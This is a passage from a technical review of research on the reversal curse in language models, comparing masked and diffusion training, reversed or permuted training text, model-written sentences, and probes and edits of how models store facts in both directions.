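The researchers applied the method to the same four Llama and Qwen models that had scored close to zero in reverse after ordinary fine-tuning. Without any paraphrases, the models scored 0.90 to 0.97 on reverse questions about the invented celebrities, including the description-first facts on which BICO had failed. Pan and colleagues scored answers more leniently than Lv and colleagues, who required exact matches, but this probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Reverse scores were 0.60 to 0.75 on the invented biographies and 0.87 to 0.93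 on the Wikipedia articles about events of 2025.

Accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning when the researchers filled the copy with random tokens, so extra text in the prompt does not by itself explain the improvement. The method failed completely when they left the copy intact, because the model could copy the document without learning it. Fixed masking rates of 50% and 75% worked about as well as random ones on the celebrity facts. Random rates may matter more when a model first learns to fill gaps than when it later uses that skill to learn new facts.

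This result limits how much of the reversal curse can be attributed to left-to-right training. The loss was still next-token prediction, but the masked copy put B before A, so the method could equally be described as a change to the training data. Under either description, the model learned the reverse direction because it had to predict A with B already in its context.

### Why random masking is an incomplete explanation

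Jeon and colleagues point out that training a masked diffusion model to fill in "___ is B" need not help it fill in "B is ___". The model could conceivably learn one rule for when B is to the right of the gap and need a separate rule for when B is to the left. Pan and colleagues' method avoids this problem, because the masked copy always comes before the answer.

Jeon and colleagues look for the missing link in a one-layer transformer. At the masked position i, the model computes a score for each candidate token. The score for A is

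z_A = Σₖ α(i,k) Y(A, xₖ)

The attention weight α(i,j) is the share of attention that position i gives to the token at position j. The storage term Y(A,B) is a single number that measures how strongly the input B supports the output A. It is the product of the matrices that embed a token, form its value vector and turn the result into logits. Most current models encode position only in the queries and keys, so position can change the attention weights but not the storage term. A token B at position j contributes α(i,j) Y(A,B) to the score for A, whichever side of the gap it is on.

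Proposition 4.1 describes how training on "___ is B" changes the storage term. If B is visible at position j and the correct answer is A, the loss L satisfies

∂L / ∂Y(A,B) ≤ −α(i,j) (1 − p(A)) < 0

The slope is negative, so a gradient step increases Y(A,B). The same step lowers Y(C,B) for every wrong answer C. Both changes help the model answer the reverse query "B is ___", which uses the same entries. Next-token training on "A is B" leaves these entries unchanged, as in the proofs by Zhu and colleagues.

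Attention determines how much of the stored link the reverse query can use. Suppose Y(A,B) has grown to 10, all other entries are zero and the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. If the gap in "___ is B" places 80% of its attention on B, the score for A is 8 and its probability is about 75%. If the gap in "B is ___" places 30% of its attention on B, the score is 3 and the probability is about 2%. That is still twenty times the chance level, but the rest of the sentence could outweigh it by slightly favoring another answer.

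### Attention from the other side

Whether the model attends to B from both sides depends on how it encodes position. The most common method, RoPE (rotary position embedding), divides the query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance between the tokens. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. If q is the query at the gap and k is the key of B, the attention scores with B at distance Δ on each side are

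S_fwd = qᵀ R(Δ) k and S_rev = qᵀ R(−Δ) k

where R is the rotation. Moving B from one side to the other changes the rotation by 2Δ. Jeon and colleagues prove that the expected correlation between the two scores is at least

(1/D) Tr R(2Δ)

where D is the number of entries in the vectors. This expression is the average of cos(2Δθ) over all the rotation speeds θ. The slow pairs hardly turn over short distances, so their cosines stay near 1 and keep the average positive. For standard settings and distances of up to 50 tokens, the bound never falls below 0.337. A token that attracts attention from one side therefore tends to attract it from the other side too.

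The proof assumes that the query is random, with no preferred direction. Given the query, the pairs of numbers in the key must be independent and have equal total variance, and each pair must vary at least as much along the query's direction as at right angles to it. Jeon and colleagues call these assumptions a statistical idealisation and do not claim that practical models satisfy them. Even with a positive correlation, B may not get enough attention, because it competes with every other token in the sentence.

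A further theorem connects training in one direction with the loss in the other. A small gradient step on the forward loss reduces the reverse loss if the gradients of the two losses point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their inner product is positive. For the column of storage terms that belong to B, the inner product is

α_fwd α_rev ⟨p_fwd − e_A, p_rev − e_A⟩ > 0

Here p_fwd and p_rev are the model's predicted probabilities for the two prompts, α_fwd and α_rev are the attention that B receives in them, and e_A has a 1 for A and zeros elsewhere. The sign follows from multiplying the two differences entry by entry. Both are negative for A and positive for every other token, so every product is positive. The theorem covers only these storage terms and a small step. It shows that forward training pushes the reverse prediction in the right direction, but not how accurate that prediction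 will become.

### Tests of the storage-and-routing theory

Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on short sequences containing a lowercase letter, its capital and some filler. The lowercase letter always came before the capital in training, and the test was to recover it when it came after. With sequences of 10 to 40 tokens, the masked model scored at least 96.9% in the trained order and between 33.9% and 55.7% in reverse. A next-token model scored over 99% in the trained order and exactly 0% in reverse.

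They then changed only the way the masked model encodes position:

| Position encoding | Effect of position | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | changes the value vectors | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | rotates queries and keys | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | adds a distance penalty to the attention score | 99.8% | 99.5% |

This is the best evidence for the theory, because all three models had the same masking objective and fitted the forward direction almost perfectly. The models rank as the theory predicts. With absolute encoding, the two positions no longer share a single number for the link from B to A. With ALiBi, the two attention scores differ only by a constant, so their correlation is exactly 1. However, a model scores better on the test if it treats every pair as symmetrical, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory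 doesn't explain how a model learns which relations have an inverse.

The theory may also help explain a result from BICO, which gives a word on the right the same position code as a word equally far to the left. Lv and colleagues made this adjustment to avoid distances unfamiliar to the model, and their results were worse without it. The adjustment should also make attention from the two sides more alike, which could be part of why it helped.

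Jeon and colleagues looked for the same signs in two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which they fine-tuned on parent–child facts in one order. In both models, the attention scores from the two sides were positively correlated, the forward and reverse gradients were aligned across all the trainable weights, and the probability of the correct reverse answer rose during training. These measurements fit the theory, but they don't show that shared storage caused the improvement in a network with many layers.

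The researchers also compared reverse accuracy with that of three next-token models. T-REx is a dataset of entities, relations and descriptions.

| Model | Objective | Trained parent first | Trained child first | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | masked diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | masked diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | next-token | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
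| Qwen2.5-7B | next-token | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | next-token | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The families are real, so the models' training data may already have included some of the answers. Dream's developers started from the weights of a next-token model, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that a bias left over from that model might explain Dream's weaker score on T-REx.

### Reversal failures in diffusion models

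An accuracy of about 50% is high beside a next-token model's 1%, but it is low beside the same model's accuracy in the forward direction. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, make the second comparison and conclude that diffusion models suffer from the reversal curse too. They first trained LLaDA-8B with random masking on 1,513 sentences of the form "A's parent is B". Then they trained it to answer the question "A's parent is whom?" They did the same with sentences about companies and their chief executives. The baseline results, before their remedy, were:

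| Test question | Parent–child | Company–CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, similar wording | 92.0% | 83.7% |
| Same direction, different wording | 24.5% | 77.8% |
| Reverse, "Whose parent is B?" or "What is B CEO of?" | 24.9% | 0.4% |
| Reverse, "Who is B's child?" or "What is B's company?" | 46.7% | 0.3% |

The parent–child column is weak evidence of a reversal curse. The model did as badly on a forward question with unfamiliar wording, "Whose child is A?", as on one of the reverse questions, and it did better on the other reverse question. Most of the drop from 92% could therefore come from the wording. The 46.7% score is also close to LLaDA's scores in Jeon and colleagues' tests, so the two groups disagree more about what to compare the score with than about how well the model does.

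The results in the company–CEO column are harder to dismiss. The model could answer the reworded forward question but almost never answered a reverse one. He and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the data. Their second training stage may also be responsible, because it masked only the answers, so for 50 passes through the data the model was trained to produce chief executives and never companies. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking only the responses during fine-tuning limits a diffusion model's ability to fill gaps in prompts, and masking both prompts and responses restores it. Coda-Forno and colleagues likewise found that masked training fails to teach reversal when A is never a prediction target.

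He and colleagues identify three causes, and the DiffER method has a remedy for each:

- **Entity fragmentation.** The model fills in parts of a name at different steps and can garble it, as when it wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". Such fragments made up 27% of the errors. DiffER hides every token of a name whenever random masking selects one of them.
- **Data asymmetry.** The training text states each fact in one order. DiffER adds reversed versions of 200 facts.
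- **Relation sparsity.** The model doesn't connect "parent" with "child". DiffER adds 200 examples of the form "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's ___".

The full method raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7% to 49.8%, and on "What is B's company?" from 0.3% to 2.9%. For Dream, reverse accuracy on the parent–child facts rose from 21.3% to 23.7%. These gains are small, although He et al. call them substantial, and the reversed training facts may account for them. If the parent–child test covered all 1,513 facts, the 200 that appeared reversed in training made up 13% of it, more than four times the gain in accuracy. Hiding whole names and adding reversed facts were about equally effective when tried separately, with scores of 48.8% and 47.8%.

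### What the other objectives cost

Uniform masking is a harder training task than next-token prediction because the model has to predict every part of a text from every other part. On Kitouni and colleagues' biographies, forward accuracy levelled off early, while reverse accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps. On WikiReversal, both were still rising after 300,000 steps, and the uniform-rate model remained less accurate than the next-token model on forward questions in the main test. Kitouni and colleagues regard this difficulty as the method's main limitation and suggest starting with easier predictions and gradually making them harder.

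Changing the objective can also make a model worse at general language modelling. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, reports that diffusion models still do worse than next-token models on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It cites a result that, if a conjecture from statistical physics holds, some gap-filling problems are computationally hard for certain kinds of data, even though predicting the same data in a suitable order is easy. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) examines an estimate that diffusion models need 16 times as much pretraining compute. The difference can be smaller on practical benchmarks. Nie and colleagues report that LLaDA performed comparably to the next-token models they built as baselines.

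Changing the objective only during fine-tuning takes much less computation than changing it during pretraining. Masked fine-tuning roughly doubled the computation per training step for Llama-3.1-8B and raised peak memory from 37.9 to 51.1 gigabytes, because each example contains the document twice. Pan and colleagues estimate that the total computation was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning, since the model needed fewer steps to reach its best accuracy. The finished model needs no extra computation to generate text, whereas a diffusion model like LLaDA processes the whole sequence again at each step.

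Neither fine-tuning method seems to harm forward performance. Llama-7B solved 38.3% of ordinary school maths problems after BICO and 38.2% after next-token training, and a version of masked fine-tuning slightly improved maths scores in two other models. But BICO needs some next-token training alongside the masking. When Lv and colleagues left it out, the model had trouble ending its answers and produced long, rambling descriptions, so by default half of BICO's training steps use next-token prediction.

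## Experiments that change the training data

Experimenters can also keep next-token prediction and reorder the training text so that B comes before A. Ordinary paraphrases leave A before B, so they didn't help with the invented celebrities or the synthetic biographies.

### Training on reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues add a reversed copy of every training text. The model still reads from left to right, but in the copy the end of the text comes first. The researchers compare four ways of making the copy. The table shows each one on a shortened version of their example, assuming that the tokenizer splits "Pfeiffer" into "Pfe" and "iffer" and leaves the other words whole.

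| Reversal | Text |
|---|---|
| None | Tom Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| By token | iffer Pfe Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise Tom |
| By word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise Tom |
| By word, names kept whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Tom Cruise |
| In random segments | to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / born in Syracuse / Tom Cruise was |

To keep names whole, the researchers run a program that detects them. For random segments, they cut the text into pieces of 1 to k tokens and put a marker, shown here as a slash, between the pieces. They make new cuts each time the model sees the text, so a name that is split on one pass may stay whole on the next.

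The model can easily tell reversed text from normal text, as it can tell French from English, so training on reversed text doesn't make it write backwards in ordinary use. Reversing the words also avoids false statements. "A whale is a mammal" becomes "mammal a is whale a", which is nonsense but doesn't mean that every mammal is a whale.

An experiment with made-up code names shows why names should stay whole. The researchers paired 10,000 names such as "a12 a64" with 10,000 others such as "b54 b42". They trained a small transformer on all the forward facts and half of the reversed ones, then tested it on the other half. Accuracy depended on the number of words in each name:

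| Training text | Two words | Three words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus a copy reversed by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Plus a copy with names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plus random segments of up to 3 tokens | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Plus random segments of up to 5 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reversal by word teaches the model to write "a64 a12" instead of the correct "a12 a64". The model apparently learns to reverse short names but can't reverse long ones.

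The biographies of invented people gave a similar result. Given all six attributes, a model trained on reversed copies that kept names whole produced the full name 99.0% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. A model trained on copies reversed word by word scored 0% on full names and 99.3% on last names. Each model could start only with the part of the name that came first in its reversed copies.

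No type of reversal helped a model name a person from a birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues point out that in a reversed biography the name comes near the end, after the other details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. But when the question included three attributes, the models trained on text reversed with names kept whole or in random segments gave the full name more than 78% of the time.

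### Results in pretraining and fine-tuning

Reverse pretraining raised a small model's score at naming real celebrities from their parents to 10.4%, while ordinary models stayed below 4%. Only 5% of the reversed text kept names whole, because detecting names took a lot of computation, and the rest was reversed word by word. Reversing text in random segments, which doesn't require detecting names, gave 6.6%. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped.

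The researchers also checked whether the reversed text harmed the model in other ways. They compared it with the same two ordinary models: a data-matched one, which read the same trillion tokens once, and a compute-matched one, which had as much training as the reverse-trained models but on twice as much original text. The average scores on nine standard benchmarks were:

| Training | Average score |
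|---|---|
| Ordinary, one trillion tokens (data-matched) | 47.5 |
| Ordinary, two trillion tokens (compute-matched) | 49.4 |
| Reversed copy by token | 48.1 |
| Reversed copy by word, some names kept whole | 47.6 |
| Reversed copy in random segments | 48.8 |

A reversed copy therefore did not lower the average score and may have raised it slightly, but new text raised it more. Reverse training is thus most attractive to a developer who has run out of new text but still has spare computing power. The differences are small, and one of the nine benchmarks, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, was too hard for these models, which all scored between 25% and 28% when guessing gives 25%.

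Reverse training worked much better when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the invented celebrities. When they reversed the order of random segments of up to 25 tokens but kept each segment intact, the model named 99.0% of the people whose names had come first in training, compared with 0% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also produced 70.0% of the descriptions that had come first, compared with 4.0%. When they kept only names intact, the model produced 89.7% of the names but 6.0% of the descriptions, because the words within long descriptions were still reversed.

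Segment length mattered for the same reason. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on descriptions rose from 10.7% with segments of up to 5 tokens to 70.7% with segments of up to 25. Results were best when the segments were long enough to hold the whole answer.

### Rearranging phrases

*Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model, Vicuna-13B, to cut each training sentence into names and short phrases. Each time the main model trains on a sentence, these pieces appear in their original order, in reverse order or in random order, with equal probability. Tags mark the rearranged versions. The model trains on one version at a time, so the training itself takes no more compute than before, and the only extra work is cutting up the sentences.

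The researchers first checked that word order was the problem. They trained Llama-7B on 1,513 facts about celebrities and their parents, in the form "A's father is B" or "A's mother is B". It correctly answered 92% to 100% of questions that gave the child, even when they used a different relation word, as in "Whose child is A?" It correctly answered only 2% to 10% of questions that gave the parent, even when they used "father" or "mother" as in training. The model is therefore unlikely to have failed because it didn't understand how the two relations are connected. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled experiments on synthetic facts.

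After permutation training on the same facts, the model answered about 95% of the questions that gave the parent. Guo and colleagues then compared different ways of rearranging the text on the invented celebrities and on the invented instructions for answering questions. They scored descriptions with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. All the scores below are for the reverse direction:

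| Rearrangement | Names | Descriptions (BLEU) | Prescribed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed by word | 4.3% | 23.2 | 10% |
| Reversed in five-word pieces | 92.7% | 39.7 | 34% |
| Reversed by phrase | 90.0% | 57.5 | 81% |
| Phrases reversed or shuffled | 95.3% | 72.1 | 87% |

Cutting the text at phrase boundaries made a large difference for descriptions and answers. It made no clear difference for names, probably because a five-word piece often contains a whole name. Shuffling helped on all three tests, most on descriptions.

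In the trained direction, the method lowered accuracy on the prescribed answers from 100% to 90%. In a model trained on parent–child facts with the parent first, it lowered accuracy on one forward question from 98.7% to 89.3%. This may be because the model was trained on the original order only a third of the time.

Golovneva and colleagues object that the pieces depend on the assistant and its instructions, and that Guo's group tested the method only on short sentences. It is unclear how well it would work on the long documents used in pretraining.

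### Sentences written by a model

A language model can usually reverse a fact in its prompt, so it can also write the missing training sentences. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in their comparison of in-context learning and fine-tuning, with two kinds of prompt:

- **Local prompts** give the model one sentence and ask what follows from it. The instructions include worked examples, one of which turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".
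- **Global prompts** give the model the whole training set and one document from it. The model then writes out the consequences of that document, using the rest of the training set where it helps.

The researchers added the results to the training data and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on everything. They tested it on four datasets:

- **Invented celebrities.** The added sentences raised reversal accuracy from near zero to about the level the model reached with the whole dataset in its prompt.
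- **Comparisons between nonsense words.** The model trained on 100 facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose between "less" and "more" in the reversed sentence. The added sentences helped more than putting the dataset in the prompt.
- **Syllogisms.** These tests require the model to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Ordinary fine-tuning gave results somewhat above chance, the dataset in the prompt gave much better ones, and the added sentences gave the best.
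- **A hierarchy of 110 categories.** The added sentences substantially improved on the above-chance reversals from ordinary fine-tuning. They helped less with categories about which the training data stated only one fact.

In all four tests, the model chose the most probable of a few given answers, which is easier than free recall. When Chaudhry and colleagues made a newer Gemini model write out every correct answer, it did poorly even after fine-tuning with the added sentences. To get a stronger comparison for their own method, they had to train the model further with rewards for correct answers.

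The added sentences also worked better when the researchers split each document into single sentences and made each one a separate training example. Otherwise the model can predict a later statement from an earlier one, as with the repeated names in the synthetic biographies.

### Supplying the reverse direction

The table below also includes masked fine-tuning and the identity bridge. The scores come from different tasks, models and scoring rules, so they don't show which method is best.

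| Method | What it adds | Does the reverse statement appear in training? | Extra computation | Best reported reversal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse training | a reversed copy of each text | as scrambled text, with B before A | twice as many training tokens | 100% on code names, 99% on invented celebrities |
| Permutation training | reordered phrases | as scrambled text, often with B before A | an assistant model cuts up each sentence | 100% on invented celebrities |
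| Model-written sentences | rephrasings and inferences | yes, in normal English | a model writes the new text, and training takes longer | near-perfect choice among four celebrities |
| Masked fine-tuning | a copy with gaps in the prompt | no, but B is often visible before the model writes A | about twice as much per training step | 97% word overlap on invented celebrities |
| Identity bridge | sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" | no | a few short sentences per fact | about 50% on two-token names, nearly 100% on one-token numbers |

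The first four methods train the model to predict A with B in its context, using the same facts as the test. This training supplies the reverse direction, so high scores don't show that the model can infer that direction from a forward sentence.

Two experiments tested whether this practice carries over to new facts. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on both normal and reversed text, using facts about invented celebrities in normal order only. Given a description, the model named none of the people whose names had come first in the fine-tuning text. Given a name, it produced 0.3% of the descriptions that had come first. When the fine-tuning also included reversed text, it named 78.3% of the people. Pretraining on a trillion tokens of reversed text had not taught the model to reverse a fact that it later saw only in normal order.

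Chaudhry and colleagues found the same with model-written sentences. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate sets of invented categories but added model-written sentences for only one. In that set, the added sentences somewhat improved the model's score on strict reversals, probably because some of them matched the test questions exactly. In the other set, they did not measurably improve on ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers left this method out of their test on the invented celebrities because the added sentences would have revealed the answers.

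Reverse training still requires the model to generalize. In the code-name experiment, the model might read "b54 b42 feature a has a12 a64" in training and then have to complete "b54 b42 is a feature of" in the test, so it must use a link learned from scrambled text to complete a normal sentence. This is harder than repeating a training example, but easier than getting from B to A without ever having seen B first. Training on model-written sentences requires less generalization, since they can state the reversed fact in almost the same words as the test.

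Other recent work also adds the reverse direction to the training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* reports that forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical when training included both orders. *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025) applies reverse training to the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, since many of these links work in both directions.

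*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) concludes that only reversing part or all of a sentence can help. The main opposing claim is from Ma and colleagues, who describe the identity bridge as the first method to break the curse without reversing the data or changing the model or its objective. The identity bridge comes closer to inference than the other methods in the table, since no training sentence leads from Bob to Alice. But its success depended on the wording and on short names, and nobody has shown that it works for ordinary full names or in pretraining.

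## Internal representations in models that can reverse a fact

A model that can name the mother from the son and the son from the mother might store one fact and use it in both directions. It might also store two entries, one for each direction, much as a bilingual dictionary lists each pair of words twice. The model's answers can look the same in both cases. But if it stores a single fact, learning or editing the forward direction should also affect the reverse, whereas if it stores two entries, it has to learn each one separately, and editing one leaves the other unchanged.

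### Training the model to produce A

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared next-token prediction with two objectives that reduce the reversal curse. One is masking in the style of BERT, and the other is masked fine-tuning, in which a next-token model restores a text from a copy with gaps in its prompt. Training showed some facts in both directions and the test facts in forward order only. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on Simple Reversals. For the other datasets, they fine-tuned BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, and Gemma-3 4B. Reversal accuracy was:

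| Dataset | Next-token prediction | BERT-style masking | Masked fine-tuning | Masked methods, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversals | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

BERT and Gemma differ in size, design and earlier training, so the two masked columns don't show which objective is better. Pan and colleagues reported 90–97% for masked fine-tuning on the same celebrities, far above the 45% here. They tested other models and gave partial credit for overlapping words, which may explain some of the difference.

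The last column shows the more important result. When the researchers hid the relation and B but never A, the models could no longer reverse any of the test facts. In masked fine-tuning, the model still had to write A as part of the complete sentence, but it could copy A from the prompt. It therefore never had to work out A from B, just as a model trained on the synthetic biographies with repeated names never had to work out a name from a birth date.

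Another test involved no reversal. The researchers trained a BERT-style model on forward sentences, sometimes hiding A or the relation but never B, and then asked it to complete "A > ___", where ">" stands for the relation. Accuracy was 0%, although the model had seen B in that position throughout training. Word order therefore seems to matter mainly because, in next-token prediction, it determines which entity the model has to predict from the other.

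Coda-Forno and colleagues call this a prediction bias and write that the model fails to learn representations for tokens it never has to predict. That claim is too strong, because the model used B to predict A and so must have learned to recognise B. It had not learned to produce B from A. The researchers also point out that chatbot developers often calculate the loss only on the answers in their training dialogues, which may have a similar effect on facts that appear only in the questions.

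On Simple Reversals, the researchers also varied which parts of the sentence they hid. With masked fine-tuning, every variant that sometimes hid A produced some correct reversals. With BERT-style masking, hiding A alone did not work reliably, and only the variant that hid both A and B succeeded consistently. Training a model to fill in "___ > B" is evidently not always enough for it to fill in "B < ___", where the blank is on the other side and the relation has a different symbol.

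After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp", so they had not simply learned that A and B belong together. They also scored 0% on the equivalent test in Simple Reversals, but that result is less informative because every entity there has a partner under every relation. The model had therefore learned a separate correct answer to "B > ___" in training.

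### Distances between a fact and its reverse

Coda-Forno and colleagues next compared the models' internal states for the two directions. They recorded the activations inside the MLP layers at the point where the model fills in the missing entity, which is B in "A > ___" and A in "B < ___". On the key-value account, these activations are the keys. The researchers measured the cosine distance between the two directions' keys and averaged it over 20 facts. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones.

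The state for the reverse query was far from the state for the forward query under both objectives. In the BERT-style model, it was about as far from the forward state as the state for an unrelated fact was.

Two distant states could still differ in a consistent way across facts, as "man" and "king" do in some word embeddings. To test this, the researchers subtracted the reverse state of each fact from its forward state. They also subtracted the states of other facts that shared its A, shared its relation or had nothing in common with it. Then they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

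After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact or to a fact with the same relation. In the BERT-style model, it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same A. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that models trained with either objective store two entries, and that the BERT-style model organises its entries more by entity. In their distance measurements, however, facts with the same A were closer together after masked fine-tuning than in the BERT-style model, which suggests the opposite about organisation.

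Both measurements could miss a fact that the model stores once. The forward state has to produce B and the reverse state has to produce A, so the two should differ whether or not they draw on the same weights. Suppose A has the vector a = (1, 0), B has the vector b = (0, 1), and the model stores their connection in a matrix M with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying from the left gives aᵀM = (0, 1), which is B. Multiplying from the right gives M b = (1, 0), which is A. The two results are perpendicular, although the same entry of M produced both. If the entities have random vectors, the difference b − a also points in a different direction for every pair, so a linear classifier has no consistent direction to detect.

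Coda-Forno and colleagues say that their conclusion applies only to linear structure and that a nonlinear connection remains possible. The training experiments are better evidence for two entries than the measurements, because they show that a model can learn one direction perfectly without learning the other.

### Withheld parents in synthetic families

Ordinary next-token training can also produce models that reverse facts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe such models in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. The researchers invented 1,000 families of ten people, each with the same structure. Two couples each have a son and a daughter. One couple's son marries the other couple's daughter, and they have a son and a daughter of their own. Eight relations, such as "husband" and "sister", give 36 facts per family. Everyone in a family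 has the same middle and last names. The training sentence "Ebony Scott Wall son Julian Scott Wall" means that Ebony's son is Julian.

The training text contained all 36 facts for each of 500 families. For each of the other 500, the researchers left out the 12 facts that name a father or a mother and used them as the test. For example, a model might read that Ebony's son is Julian and later have to name Julian's mother. It could learn from the complete families how parents and children correspond.

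The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 206 million parameters on this text 27 times, using nine strengths of weight decay and three random seeds for each. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but their scores on the missing parents varied widely:

- With weight decay below 1, every model did badly.
- At higher settings, some models became nearly perfect while others still did badly, depending on the random seed.

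The researchers compared models that scored below 40% with models that scored above 98%. Each family has three mothers and three fathers, so a model that knew the family and guessed among the mothers or the fathers would score about 33%. The low-scoring models may have done little more than guess in this way.

Kim and colleagues argue that weight decay makes a model less likely to memorise each fact separately. This agrees with the identity bridge theory, in which pressure towards small weights favours a table that also works in reverse. But developers of large language models commonly set weight decay to about 0.1, and all three of these small models failed at that level.

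### One matrix for both directions

To find out what the successful models had learned, Kim and colleagues recorded the vector that each layer forms at the end of a person's name. They then tested three rules that might connect the subject's vector s with the object's vector o:

- **Translation:** o ≈ s + v, with one fixed shift v for each relation.
- **Linear map:** o ≈ W s + b, where W and b depend on the relation and o is the final-layer state from which the model predicts the object.
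- **Bilinear score:** sᵀ M o, where the matrix M depends on the relation. The score should be close to 1 if the fact is true and close to 0 if it is false.

Translation has a weakness with siblings. Jamie and Julian have the same mother, so if the same shift took each child's vector exactly to their mother's, the two children would need identical vectors.

The bilinear score doesn't have this problem, and it can be read in both directions. In one of the families, Emily's son is Jacob and Jacob's son is Dalton. Let their vectors be (1, 0, 0) for Emily, (0, 1, 0) for Jacob and (0, 0, 1) for Dalton. The matrix for "son" then has the rows

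(0, 1, 0)
(0, 0, 1)
(0, 0, 0)

The score is 1 when s is Emily and o is Jacob, so Emily's son is Jacob. Swapping them gives 0, so the matrix doesn't encode that Jacob's son is Emily. To find Emily's son, we multiply the matrix by her vector on the left, which gives (0, 1, 0), or Jacob. To find Jacob's parent, we multiply the matrix by his vector on the right, which gives (1, 0, 0), or Emily.

The transpose Mᵀ expresses the same thing as a separate relation. The score is a single number, and a single number equals its own transpose, so

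sᵀ M o = oᵀ Mᵀ s

If the matrix M scores "the son of s is o", then its transpose Mᵀ scores "a parent of o is s". The model doesn't need a second matrix for the inverse relation as long as it can multiply M by a vector from either side.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the geometry of a similar probe, which classifies the relation between two words. For a given word and relation, the probe's matrix defines a direction in the model's vector space. Words with that relation to the given word should lie further along this direction than other words.

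Kim and colleagues fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others, all of which had complete facts in the training text. Guessing among the plausible members of a family would be right 33% of the time. In the successful models, the bilinear score was more than 95% accurate in layers 6 to 9. The other two rules stayed near or below 33%, although translation worked for husbands and wives. In the failed models, none of the three rules did well in any layer.

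The researchers also checked whether the matrices could be combined and inverted the way family relations can. A father is the mother's husband, so multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should give a matrix that works for "father". Transposing the matrix for "husband" should give one that works for "wife". Both tests worked in the middle layers of the successful models and failed in the other models.

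The transpose tests covered only the husband–wife and brother–sister relations, which the training text states in both directions. They did not cover the parent–child relation, which the models had to reverse. Testing that relation is difficult partly because the transpose of "son" applies equally to fathers and mothers, so it doesn't exactly match either relation. The tests therefore fit the idea that the model found Julian's mother by using "son" backwards, but they don't show it directly.

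The probe also needs the vectors of both people, which makes it more like a multiple-choice question than free recall. Kim and colleagues suspect that attention heads carry out the bilinear comparison, because an attention score is also a product of two vectors with a matrix between them. They did not test this. The mechanism also wouldn't explain how the model produces the mother's name, because attention compares tokens already in the prompt and her name is not yet among them.

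### Edits that spread to related facts

The editing experiment tests more directly whether two facts share their storage. Kim and colleagues used families whose facts had all appeared in training, so the models had read both that A's husband is B and that B's wife is A. To change A's husband to B′, another member of the family, they fine-tuned the model on one sentence stating the new fact, updating only the output weights of the MLP in a single layer. They made 50 such edits to each model and repeated them for each of the 12 layers.

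After the edit, nearly all the models named B′ as A's husband. The researchers then asked who the wife, son and daughter of B′ were, and who the children's father was. The edit carried over well to these facts in the successful models but hardly at all in the failed ones, as with most edits to ordinary language models. The successful models also preserved unrelated facts better.

Before the edit, both kinds of model could recall the marriage in either direction. In the failed models, changing one direction left the other intact, which suggests that the two were stored separately. The same edit changed both directions in the successful models, which suggests that they depended on the same weights. Models trained on the same text can therefore answer the same questions correctly and still store the facts differently.

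The family name "Scott Wall" appears in the questions about both A and B′, so a change that depends partly on this name would affect both. This gives the edit an unusual advantage. "Eiffel Tower" and "Rome" share no words, and edits to the tower's location did not change answers to questions about the city. But the shared name can't fully explain the result, because the models that failed had it too.

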